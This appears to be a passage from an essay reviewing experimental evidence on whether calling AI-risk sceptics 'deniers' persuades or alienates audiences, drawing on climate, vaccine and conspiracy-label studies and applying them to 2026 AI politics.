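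Pinker had by then signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could "escape human control" while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. Pinker's signature, the first on the list, shows him publicly opposing one of the richest AI developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he is a sceptic who serves the industry. It does not show that he now fears losing control of AI, because the statement attributes that warning to Anthropic, and someone who thinks the warning overblown could still object to a company that issues it and keeps building the technology. Marcus also signed, as did Yampolskiy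 and Bregman, who have both compared AI sceptics to climate deniers.

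## What calling people deniers does to an audience

Campaigners sometimes need the support of people they have insulted, as the mix of signatories to the Anthropic statement shows. So even a writer who is sure that someone fits the definition of a denier has to think about how readers will react to the word.

Suppose a columnist calls Marcus an AI risk denier. The column's readers may include Marcus, people who share his views, people who are undecided and people who already agree with the columnist, and they may react differently.

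| Audience | The label helps if they | The label harms if they |
|---|---|---|
| The person labelled | look at the evidence again, or drop a misleading argument | harden their view or stop listening |
| That person's allies | stop repeating a bad argument | close ranks, or adopt the label as a badge |
| The undecided | learn that a claim is well established, or that someone is misleading them | distrust the accuser, or ignore an honest critic |
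| The speaker's own side | act on a danger they already accept | stop reading opponents, or hide their own doubts |

Calling someone a denier can persuade undecided people without helping them. Many experts share Marcus's doubts about extinction by 2030, so a voter is worse informed if the column convinces them that he is not worth reading. An experiment can measure whether the label persuades people, but not whether it is deserved.

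### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about the same person described as a "denier", as a "sceptic" or in neutral terms, and then compared their reactions. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on climate change, vaccines or AI. Until someone runs one, claims about how the label affects an audience rest on experiments with other words, studies of tone and party cues, and argument.

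Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how group loyalties shape people's views of risk, came close to proposing the experiment. The journalist Andrew Revkin had watched a talk by Bill Nye, the television science presenter, and asked Kahan what evidence there was about the term "climate change denier". In the Cultural Cognition Project's *What inferences can be drawn from empirical evidence about the science-communication impact*, Kahan answers that opinions on some risks have become signs of group membership, and that people judge an expert partly by whether the expert seems friendly to their group. When Nye talks about "deniers", many open-minded listeners may conclude that he dislikes people like them and stop treating him as an expert.

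Kahan calls these ideas "conjectures" extrapolated from other studies. He suggests showing a recording of Nye to a sample of the public and checking whether viewers become more divided along cultural lines than people who haven't seen it. That would test Nye's whole performance, so researchers who wanted to measure the effect of the word alone would need two recordings that differ only in that word.

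### Experiments on "conspiracy theory"

The closest thing to a test of "denier" is a set of experiments on "conspiracy theory", another phrase that people use to dismiss an opponent's view. Wood, in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected the phrase to make claims less believable. He asked 150 Americans to rate how likely various claims were, from 1 to 5. Some were speculative, such as that the government secretly carries out terrorism on its own soil, and others described real events, such as the mind-control experiments that American officials ran on unwitting citizens. Half the survey forms called the claims "conspiracy theories" and the rest called them "ideas". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 under both labels. The real events scored slightly higher as "conspiracy theories", 3.34 against 3.23, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

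People may already have had opinions about those claims, so Wood invented a scandal for a second experiment. He showed 802 Americans a news story about Canada's Conservative party misusing public money to win an election. One version had "Conspiracy Theories" in the headline and the other had "Corruption Allegations". Readers rated how believable the accusations were from 1 to 7. The average was 4.81 with the "Conspiracy Theories" headline and 4.89 with the other, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations.

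Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Wood's second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, so it is good evidence against an effect much larger than that. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.1, which would have taken about four times as many people to detect reliably.

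A later paper, *Is the label 'conspiracy theory' a cause or a consequence of disbelief* (2021), repeated the test with 170 people and again found no effect. It proposes instead that people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it. If "denier" works the same way, a columnist who calls Marcus a denier is mostly telling readers the columnist's own opinion of him.

*Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?* (2024) challenges Wood's conclusion. In its survey, 1,000 Americans each judged one of three statements about the assassination of President Kennedy. The first was that people other than Lee Harvey Oswald were involved. The second added that this "conspiracy theory" was justified. The third instead called it an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory". On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in a wider plot was 6.25 with the first wording, 6.22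 with the second and 4.78 with the third. The drop is about half a standard deviation, far more than anything Wood found.

The third statement differed from the others in more than its label. It stated outright that the belief was unjustified, and agreeing with it meant rejecting the plot. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement. If everyone had leaned towards "true" by 0.7 points, belief would have looked 0.7 too high with the first wording and 0.7 too low with the third, which would account for nearly the whole difference. The effect may still be partly real, and open contempt may well do more than a single word in a headline, but the survey cannot separate such an effect from the tendency to agree.

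The same paper's stronger point is that Wood asked people in private what they believed, but a label may make people unwilling to admit their beliefs in public. An anonymous survey would not detect this effect.

These experiments are also limited evidence about "denier" because it describes a person, whereas "conspiracy theory" describes a claim. Wood suspects that films and television have given "conspiracy theory" a certain glamour, while "denier" is associated with the Holocaust. Readers may dismiss the milder "conspiracy theory" but react strongly to "denier", in either direction.

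### Experiments on insults

Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, tested how rudeness affects bystanders in four experiments with 3,226 Americans. They published their main plans in advance. Participants read an invented social media exchange in which one person spread misinformation and another corrected it. Three of the experiments concerned a vaccine against a fictitious disease, "dysomeria", and the fourth concerned genetically modified food. In the hostile versions, the writers swore, insulted each other and wrote in capital letters.

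The third experiment, with 1,200 people, compared a polite correction, an insulting one and none at all. These are its results in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the first condition left people better disposed towards the vaccine:

| Comparison | Attitude to the vaccine | Intention to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Polite correction against none | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Insulting correction against none | 0.32 | 0.31 |
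| Insulting correction against polite | −0.09 | −0.06 |

An insulting correction kept most of the benefit of a polite one. In Schmid and Werner's first experiment, insults reduced the correction's benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations, but most effects of hostility were smaller when they combined their experiments. Leaving the misinformation unanswered was much worse, lowering attitudes by about half a standard deviation. These results are the best experimental support for people who would rather be blunt than let a falsehood pass.

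But the insults did consistently make the speaker seem less competent. Similarly, König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, varied the language of a scientific debate and found that people trusted a speaker less, and considered the information less credible, when the speaker complained of "really dumb methodological mistakes" instead of "methodological mistakes". Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021), in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, also report that a heated style can damage trust in experts.

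The findings are consistent if readers can think less of a speaker and still accept a good argument. In Schmid and Werner's experiments, the speaker could rebut the misinformation directly with facts. Someone who warns of an AI takeover often asks the public to accept a judgement about systems that do not exist yet, which most people cannot check. They have to rely more on whether the speaker seems competent, so an insult may do the speaker more harm in the AI debate than it did in the vaccine experiments, though nobody has tested this.

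Readers might not even treat "denier" as an insult. It is milder than the swearing in these experiments, but it is a more serious accusation because it implies dishonesty rather than stupidity.

### How the people labelled and their allies react

Schmid and Werner measured bystanders' reactions, but people who are themselves accused may react differently. *The cost of attributing moral blame* describes experiments in which meat eaters read about factory farming. One version of the text blamed them for the animals' suffering, another absolved them and a third was neutral. One of the experiments had a final sample of 316 people, recruited through social media and on a college campus. The version that blamed readers made them more defensive and produced reactance, the resistance that arises when people feel a message is pushing them. These participants were ordinary people accused of something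 they do every day, whereas a sceptical professor with a newsletter may be more used to criticism, or have more to lose by giving way.

Reactance does not always lead to backfire, in which a message moves its audience away from the view it argues for. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They found no overall evidence that telling people how many scientists accept climate change backfired, though it may have irritated conservatives. Zhou (2016) found backfire in a survey experiment with Republicans and independents who lean Republican. Those who read a paragraph arguing for action on climate change became more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves and surer of their views. The 20 experiments are stronger evidence than one, though they tested a different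 message. None of this research tested the effect of the word "denier" by itself. A message that states a fact may annoy people less than one that accuses them of refusing to see it.

Experimenters who study public arguments about science often leave out committed opponents. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, which used mock television debates about vaccination, recruited no science deniers, because they are less willing than the general public to change their minds. That is sensible if the aim is to protect viewers, but a columnist cannot learn from such experiments how being called a denier would affect Marcus.

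Allies may respond by adopting the insult, as Mehdi Hasan did when he declared himself a proud "deficit denier". The climate scientist Richard Lindzen told the BBC in 2010 that he preferred "denier" to "skeptic", because "skeptic" implies doubt about a strong case, and he did not think the case for climate alarm was strong. Mitchell reports in *Exploring social identity within the anti-vaccine movement* that a significant portion of Americans identify with the label "anti-vaxx". Such a survey cannot show whether the label strengthened anyone's opposition to vaccines. But someone who has made "anti-vaxxer" part of their identity would have to give up a group to change their mind about a vaccine.

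*How does the public view election deniers?* (2023), a Public Wise survey of American registered voters, suggests that a label can attract some people while repelling others. It asked about voting for a candidate widely described as an "election denier". Among moderates, 57% said they would be less likely to support such a candidate, compared with 17% of conservatives. Another 40% of conservatives said they would be more likely to.

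The survey did not ask a comparison group about a candidate who "says the 2020 election was stolen". Conservatives who agree with that statement might support the candidate whatever anyone calls him, so the label may have had no effect of its own. Public Wise, which campaigns against election denial, sees a chance to define the term more broadly. The New York Sun's *Poll Finds ‘Election Denier’ Label Fails to Move Voters*, an opinion column about a Rasmussen poll, argues that the "slur" does not persuade people and that politicians should drop it. Neither poll can show whether the label itself affects voters, because neither randomly varied the wording.

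Public Wise also found that voters disagreed about what an election denier is. Only 57% said it was always true that an election denier rejects Joe Biden's victory in 2020, the definition many news organisations use. "AI risk denier" is likely to cause at least as much confusion, because the phrase doesn't specify which of the five claims about AI someone rejects.

### Party cues and the name of the issue

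People often form opinions on unfamiliar subjects by following politicians they like or opposing those they dislike. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied this in American climate coverage, using news archives, opinion polls and a survey experiment. They concluded that messages from Democratic politicians had helped make Republicans more sceptical about climate change. On this account, even a true statement about the climate can make Republicans less inclined to believe it when it comes from a Democrat. The study was about who delivers a message, but it matters for labels too, because a word associated with one party may reveal the speaker's side before the argument begins.

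The name of an issue can also affect how divided the public looks. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *“Global Warming” or “Climate Change”?*, asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real. Each person saw one of the two names at random. These are the percentages who thought it was happening:

| | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | +16.2 points |
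| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 points |
| Gap between the parties | 42.9 points | 26.2 points | −16.7 points |

Schwartz's *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance* describes a nationally representative Cornell survey that found the same pattern, again because of Republicans.

These results show that a small change of wording can matter a great deal to one party and not at all to the other, but they don't show that the term "climate change" persuaded anybody. Schuldt and colleagues asked some respondents whether the world's temperature had been "going up", under the name global warming, and others whether it had been "changing", under the name climate change. A Republican who thought temperatures had moved in both directions could consistently reject global warming and accept climate change. Schuldt and colleagues point out that a cold day seems to contradict "warming"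 but not "change". The experiment tested names for a phenomenon, so it is more relevant to whether people should say "AI risk" or "AI doom" than to what they should call a person who rejects it.

### The reviews of climate labels

Researchers who object to "denier" usually argue that it polarizes people. In 2010 a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* sorted climate scientists into those convinced and those unconvinced by the evidence, and used words including "denier" and "skeptic" for the second group. *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?* (O'Neill and Boykoff, 2010), a letter to the journal, responded that the right term depends on the subject and the context. O'Neill and Boykoff warned that using the terms indiscriminately would "further polarize views on climate change" and reduce news coverage to finger-pointing. The researchers behind the original paper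 answered that scholars already used the concept of denialism widely and that their broad category was useful.

*Labeling opinions in the climate debate* (2015), a review by Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman, takes the argument further. It concludes that labels serve to isolate and dismiss people on every side, and that academics who invent ever finer labels are neglecting people's reasons for their opinions. Sharman (2015), in *Why we need to lose labels in the climate debate*, gives four ways in which this happens:

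- Labels are insulting, so they make the debate look like a fight and encourage stereotypes.
- They name only the people at the extremes, whose identities then harden, and there is no word for the many people who take little part in the debate.
- They fix opinions that might otherwise have changed, because calling people "deniers" or "warmists" gives everyone else a reason not to listen to them.
- They are too crude to describe what a person thinks and why.

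An audience can't tell from the word "denier" what someone thinks. A reader who commented on Yale Climate Connections' *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On* (2012) complained that people had called him a denier because he expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by about 1.8°C instead of 3°C. He may have been wrong about the number, but he accepted that carbon dioxide causes warming. The label would be just as uninformative for someone who accepted that AI could cause extinction but put the chance at 1% when most of the accuser's friends put it at 10%.

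Sharman's other three points are predictions about behaviour, and the review and the letter offer arguments for them but no measurements. People use more labels in bitter disputes, but the bitterness may come first. Researchers would need to show that groups who hear the labels drift further apart than similar groups who do not. It is also unclear how much would change if everyone stopped saying "denier", since people who dislike each other can usually find another word.

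The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet told Yale Climate Connections that "denier" stigmatises an opponent morally and "potentially loses your audience in the middle", where he thought environmental groups and moderate conservatives might agree on a carbon tax. The Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse* quotes a similar warning from John Besley, an expert on public dialogue. Besley thinks the person attacked does not care about the name, but onlookers without time to study the arguments will notice which side sounds like ideologues. This is plausible and fits the finding that insults make a speaker seem less competent. But Schmid and Werner's onlookers mostly accepted the insulting correction anyway, so Besley may overestimate how many the speaker would lose.

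### False balance and the case for a blunt word

The best argument for "denier" is that the polite alternatives can also mislead people. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published an analysis of 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers printed between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Readers of those articles would have thought scientists were evenly divided when they were not. Journalists make this problem worse if they call the people on the weaker side "sceptics", a word scientists proudly use about themselves.

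Mark Boslough, a physicist, made this complaint in a campaign to stop the media from writing "climate skeptic". He told The New York Times the phrase was wrong because "these people do not embrace the scientific method". Kloor (2012), in *When a Science Journal Uses Loaded Language*, recalls asking fellow journalists whether they preferred "skeptic" or "denier". None of them used "denier", but most also disliked "skeptic" as a label for everyone. Bryan Walsh of *Time* thought "climate denier" carried "a whole lot more judgment" in a single word.

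In September 2015 the Associated Press told its journalists to avoid both "skeptics" and "deniers", and to write "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science". Scientists had told it that "skeptics" was too generous, and people called "deniers" had said the word recalled Holocaust denial. In May 2019 *The Guardian*, by contrast, told its writers to prefer "climate science denier" to "climate sceptic". It also recommended "global heating" over "global warming", to describe the danger more precisely.

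Both organisations based their decisions on judgements about accuracy and fairness, not on experiments with readers. Both "climate science denier" and "those who reject mainstream climate science" specify what the person rejects, which "denier" alone does not. The Associated Press's wording is longer and works less well as a slogan, but that doesn't matter for a newspaper.

Avoiding offence can also deprive readers of information. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which researchers removed every mention of what causes climate change from a news story. Readers then felt less strongly that the story was trying to manipulate or persuade them. A newspaper that did the same would annoy fewer people, but it would also omit a finding on which climate scientists agree.

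Whether these arguments apply to AI depends on the claim. A television programme would create false balance if it gave equal time to an investigator of the Hugging Face attack and to someone who said OpenAI had made it up. Giving Hubinger and Marcus equal time on the chance of extinction would not be false balance, because experts disagree widely about it. A presenter who introduced Marcus as a denier would mislead viewers by suggesting that experts had settled the question.

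Journalists can also correct false balance without using the label. Maxwell Boykoff, who helped to expose the problem, does not find "denier" useful. In Schmid and Werner's experiments, a polite correction worked at least as well as a rude one, so a journalist can say clearly that a statement is false without deciding what sort of person made it. The Yale Climate Connections article also quotes a defence of the term from the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution and climate science. The center says it uses "denier" descriptively, for brevity and because scholars already use it. This is a fair account of its intent, but readers who associate the word with the Holocaust will not have read that explanation.

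Another argument for the label is that it energises people who already agree. Boykoff accepts that words such as "denier" and "warmist" are more useful than milder ones to people who want to "rally their bases". Nisbet adds that strong words bring visitors to websites and make audiences loyal. Campaigns need volunteers and donations, and few people will offer either just because an opponent has misjudged a probability. None of the experiments above measured this benefit, so it would be wrong to assume that the label does only harm.

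But the same word can turn supporters against one another. Joe Nocera, a *New York Times* columnist who accepted climate science, wrote that the economic benefits of the Keystone XL oil pipeline outweighed its environmental risks. The climate blogger Joe Romm called him a member of the "climate ignorati" and, when Nocera replied, questioned whether he really took the threat seriously. The Breakthrough Institute sees this as an attack on a potential ally. Supporters of a pause in AI research could treat Bregman the same way.

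### Is AI already a party issue?

Labels are more dangerous when they can turn a concern shared by both parties into a concern of only one. Americans' concern about AI had not split by party by late 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey published that November, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans were more likely than Democrats, by 54% to 36%, to have at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Such trust often depends on which party holds the White House, so this gap may reflect views of President Trump more than views of AI.

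The survey came before the attack on Hugging Face and the 2026 elections, and it asked about everyday AI, not extinction. The election results do not suggest that the public has since split neatly by party. Voters rejected data centres in almost every local ballot, which one party's voters could hardly have done alone unless nearly all of those places leaned the same way. But people oppose data centres for many reasons, so these votes are poor evidence of what either party's voters think about AI risk.

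Politicians and campaigners have begun to give the public party cues, including Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence, Sacks's attack on Anthropic and the Kansas advertisement against Sanders. Among Public First's candidates, Democrats also did better in November. Democrats may conclude that the issue helps them, and Republicans that it belongs to their opponents.

Climate change followed a similar path. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on whether global warming had begun, but a large gap opened over the next decade. Labels were at most a small part of the reason, since companies, think tanks and politicians were also trying to sway public opinion. Still, the example shows that early agreement between the parties may not last.

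"Denier" is a risky word in arguments about AI because many Americans know it from the climate debate. A Republican who has heard it from Democrats for twenty years may take "AI risk denier" as a sign that AI safety is another Democratic cause. Borrowing the language of the climate debate also makes it easier to believe Dossier's claim that fear of AI is a copy of climate alarm. This argument extends Kahan's conjecture, and a survey experiment could test it by showing Republicans and Democrats the same article with and without the word.

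Such an experiment should report each party's results separately, because an average could hide a loss of concern in one party. Suppose half of Republicans and half of Democrats are worried about AI risk, and a campaign built on the word "denier" raises the figure to 62% among Democrats but lowers it to 44% among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, overall concern has risen from 50% to 53%, which looks like a success, but the parties are now 18 points apart. Any federal AI law needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress, so a campaign that gains Democrats but loses Republicans could win more supporters overall and still make such a law less likely to pass.

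The danger is smaller when the accuser and the audience are on the same political side. Futrelle was addressing his own side, so his readers had little reason to think he despised their politics. Some may have taken the charge more seriously because it came from an ally. If a Democratic senator used his headline in a speech, Republicans would hear it from an opponent.

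## Naming tactics and interests instead of people

A writer who gives up the word "denier" still has to answer false and misleading statements about AI. The writer can correct a statement, warn readers about a tactic before they meet it, disclose a speaker's interests, or report how many experts disagree. Researchers have tested all four, mostly on vaccines and climate change. Scientists had already reached an answer on those topics, but they often haven't on AI.

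Seth Baum recommended several of these methods for AI in 2018. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, a summary for his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he explains that a false statement can linger in people's memories even after they accept a correction, so he would rather stop misinformation from spreading. He suggests educating prominent AI researchers, many of whom specialise in something other than superintelligence. He compares them to television weather forecasters, whose views on climate change much of the public respects, although their expertise is in short-term weather. He also wants spreading misinformation to damage people's reputations, and he proposes legal requirements like those in the Philip Morris case.

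These measures depend on someone having already established what is false. Judge Kessler, for example, had proof of fraud before she restricted what tobacco companies could say. A statement about a recorded incident can be proved false, but most statements about superintelligence are forecasts. Damaging a researcher's reputation for forecasting a low risk would punish dissent.

### Correcting the claim or exposing the tactic

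In 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch compared topic rebuttals, which give the facts, with technique rebuttals, which explain what is wrong with the argument. In their example, a Mr Miller says that nobody should have to accept a vaccine until it is 100% safe. Someone using a topic rebuttal would describe the vaccine's good safety record, while someone using a technique rebuttal would point out that he is asking for the impossible, since not even aspirin is 100% safe.

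Schmid and Betsch ran six online experiments, five on vaccination and one on climate change, with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Every participant heard or read a message from a speaker who rejected the science. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to receive a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, both, or no reply.

Leaving the speaker unanswered did the most damage. These are the benefits of each kind of rebuttal in standard deviations:

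| Rebuttal | Attitude to vaccination or climate action | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Topic (the facts) | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique (the flaw in the argument) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Using both kinds of rebuttal was not detectably better than using one. Neither kind backfired, even among American conservatives, who benefited about twice as much as liberals, or more. The speaker had also done conservatives more harm, so a rebuttal had more to repair. Schmid and Betsch had not designed the experiments to compare political groups, and they treat that difference as only suggestive.

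Rebuttals reduced the damage, but in five of the six experiments the audience still generally ended up less favourable to the scientific position than before the discussion. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise scientists to turn down a debate if their refusal would lead the organisers to cancel it. They measured opinions immediately after the discussion, so the benefits of rebuttal may have faded later.

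A topic rebuttal should work for AI when the facts are available. If someone says OpenAI made up the Hugging Face attack, a journalist can describe what investigators found. But there are no comparable facts for answering Marcus on extinction by 2030.

Technique rebuttals require less knowledge about the future. *Dossier* argued that failed predictions about the climate discredit warnings about AI, and anyone can explain the flaw in that argument without knowing how dangerous AI is. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so readers should conclude only that this reason is a poor one. In all six experiments, the speaker who rejected the science was wrong, so the experiments can't show whether an audience would notice an unfair technique rebuttal. If audiences wouldn't notice, a skilled debater could use the method just as well against a sound argument.

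### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading tactic before they meet it, so that it persuades them less. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened form of the tactic, and it explains what is wrong with the tactic so that they can recognise the real thing later.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested a warning that used the tobacco industry as its example. Some of the 392 American participants read about an old cigarette advertisement which boasted that 20,679 physicians had called Lucky Strikes "less irritating". The text explained that companies use people who seem to be experts but have no relevant expertise, and said that similar tactics occur in the climate debate. Some participants then read a real website's account of a petition against climate science, which the warning had not mentioned.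 The petition had more than 31,000 signatories, but a bachelor's degree in science was enough to sign it, and over 99% of them had no expertise in climate science.

On average, people who read neither text estimated that 54.5% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming. The figure was 44.5% among those who read only about the petition and 51.6% among those who read the warning first. These averages varied too much to be conclusive, but the political results were clearer. Cook and colleagues measured support for free markets, which goes with conservative views in the United States, instead of asking about party. The petition widened the gap between strong supporters of free markets and other people. Among those who read the warning first, the gap was slightly narrower than among those who read neither text.

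Besides protecting people from the petition, the warning seems to have narrowed the gap in support for climate policy, whether or not people went on to read about the petition. Cook and colleagues suggest that supporters of free markets resist being misled because they see it as an attack on their freedom to be well informed. If so, reactance can make a warning more effective, because a reader who would resent being called a denier may equally resent a company that hires someone to fool them.

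The evidence on how long the protection lasts is somewhat mixed. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reports full protection against climate misinformation a week later, but *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* cites several more recent studies that raise doubts about this.

A warning about fake experts would be hard to apply to AI because people disagree about who the real experts are. Baum's comparison with weather forecasters implies that a specialist in image recognition may know little about superintelligence. But many of those who study superintelligence full time took up the subject because they were already worried. A warning against either group would teach the public to ignore people who may be right.

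Another experiment by Cook and colleagues points to the same danger. 572 people read a news article that gave equal space to both sides of the climate debate, some of them after reading how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate. The warning stopped the article from lowering these readers' estimate of scientific agreement, and it slightly reduced their trust in scientists who reject the consensus. That is a reasonable result for climate science, but a similar warning about AI could make people trust LeCun less without giving them any reason to.

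People on any side can inoculate an audience against claims, including true ones. A reader who has learned from Seymour to treat talk of extinction as a sales pitch may discount Coxon's resignation before finding out why he resigned. Futrelle complained about much the same reaction among progressives.

### Disclosing interests

Reporting a speaker's conflict of interest strongly reduces belief in what the speaker says. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave people a series of unfamiliar scientific claims. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. The next sentence sometimes criticised the research or Martinez himself, for example by saying that he had left out a control group, invented data, worked for years as a paid consultant to the powder's maker, or earned his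 degree at a university with low standards.

Barnes and colleagues ran the experiment with 439 students and then with 199 adults. People rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". These are the average drops in support:

| What people read about the researcher | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Invented data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
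| Made a serious error in this research | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Had a reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Had a degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The differences among the first four rows were small enough to be chance, and the effects in the last two rows could be zero. A consultancy therefore did as much damage as fraud, while attacks on the researcher's competence did almost none. If people judge AI sceptics in the same way, mentioning a sceptic's shares in an AI company will do much more damage than calling the sceptic ignorant.

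That seems too harsh on people with conflicts of interest. A consultancy is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't remove the claim's support as invented data does. Still, participants had nothing else to go on, and they may simply have ignored a source they no longer trusted. Barnes and colleagues give the average starting score for one claim as 3.03, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The typical effect of a conflict of interest would move it to between 3.6 and 3.9, just onto the unfavourable side.

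Disclosing conflicts of interest can discredit true claims as easily as false ones. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say medical research is full of conflicts of interest. Vaccines work even though some of those conflicts are real.

This is a serious problem in the AI debate because many of the people who understand the technology have worked for the companies that make it. Disclosure would count against Hubinger's warnings as well as LeCun's reassurances. A fair newspaper would disclose both men's interests in the same way and print the evidence for and against each claim alongside them, so that readers have a better basis for judging the claims.

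### Reporting how many experts agree

A consensus message is a statement of how many experts agree on a claim. It is meant for people who cannot judge the evidence themselves but are willing to trust those who can. In the 20 climate experiments that Rode and colleagues combined, such messages improved attitudes by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, with an effect of 0.11 among liberals and 0.06 among conservatives. That gap could easily be chance, though 20 experiments are too few to rule out a small difference. Other kinds of climate message had similar effects.

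Whether studies find that consensus messages cause reactance depends partly on their design. One team found reactance among Republicans and independents who doubted climate change, and another team disputed this. According to Rode and colleagues, the communication researchers Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart then tried both teams' designs. They found more reactance among people who read a consensus message than among people who read nothing, mainly because of Republicans. Critics replied that the political difference was small. The comparison also doesn't show whether any attempt at persuasion would have annoyed the same people. And someone may resent a message but still move slightly towards it, which would explain reactance without backfire.

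Messages about the scientific consensus change what people think scientists believe much more than what people believe themselves. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which involved 10,527 people, found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations on perceptions of scientific agreement. The effects on people's own beliefs were between 0.06 and 0.10, and the messages had no direct effect on support for public action. They worked better on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists, which is encouraging for anyone worried about polarization.

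Most of this research used near-unanimous agreement. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, also asked about weaker agreement. They had Americans imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change, and rate their own belief in it at each level. Each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by an average of 0.24 points on a 100-point scale, so going from 50% to 75% would add about six points. But when agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants became less convinced. Orchinik and colleagues explain that people also use the figure to judge the scientists, and can take near-unanimity as a sign of either skill or bias.

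In theory, then, a partial consensus can persuade people. In an experiment using a real one, researchers told Americans that 65% of scientists favoured expanding nuclear power. This raised estimates of scientific support, but the researchers found no sign that it improved participants' attitudes to nuclear power.

For AI, the main difficulty is finding a true statement to put in the message. A campaigner could say that most AI researchers surveyed want research on reducing AI's risks to have higher priority. "Experts agree that AI could wipe us out" would be misleading, because many experts doubt it. The 5% median from the AI Impacts survey could also mislead readers who mistook it for the share of researchers who believe in the risk.

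An accurate message could also reduce concern. Before the Harvard event on AI extinction, people there put the risk at around 50%, so hearing of a median estimate of 5% might have reassured some of them. A campaigner who would publish the figure only for audiences likely to find it alarming is not trying to inform people.

Trust is another limit. A ScienceBlog report is headlined *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. Still, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which consensus messages about AI indirectly increased support for AI research by making people think that more scientists agreed. Those messages were about AI's benefits, so an AI company could use the same method as its critics.

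Baum recommends building a consensus before publicising it. That is the right order if researchers reach agreement by testing one another's arguments, but if they make doubters afraid to speak, the published level of agreement will no longer reflect what experts think.

### Choosing who delivers the correction

In a 2018 study, the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested whether it matters who corrects a false statement about the climate. Americans read an article in which Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, called the science unsettled. Some also read a correction from scientists, from Democrats or from Republicans. The corrections cited the same climate report and ended with the same quotation, but attributed the quotation to different people. The Republican correction was the most persuasive.

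In their pilot study, Republicans rated the evidence that climate change exists on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average was 6.4 with no correction, 6.5 after a correction from Democrats, 7.2 after one from scientists and 7.6 after one from fellow Republicans. The exact figures deserve little weight because each group had only about 50 or 60 Republicans and the quotations in the pilot differed.

The result has two likely explanations. Republican readers may trust a member of their own party more because they assume the speaker shares their values. A Republican politician who accepts climate science also seems to have something to lose by saying so, which makes the statement more credible to everyone. Republican readers had both reasons to believe a Republican speaker, so we cannot tell from their reactions which mattered more.

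The second reason is weaker for AI because the parties have not yet taken clear sides. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so a Republican senator who asks for safety rules is not obviously defying Republican voters. Shared values could still help, and a campaign would be wise to recruit speakers from both parties before voters treat AI as one party's issue.

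An AI investor who admits that a product is dangerous may be a closer match for the Republican who accepts climate science. But the admission will persuade an audience only if they think it goes against the speaker's interests, and many people suspect that warnings from AI executives are advertising.

### Messages about AI risk

Focus groups suggest that executives' warnings do not persuade everyone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. In July 2026, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account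 of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. The account had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

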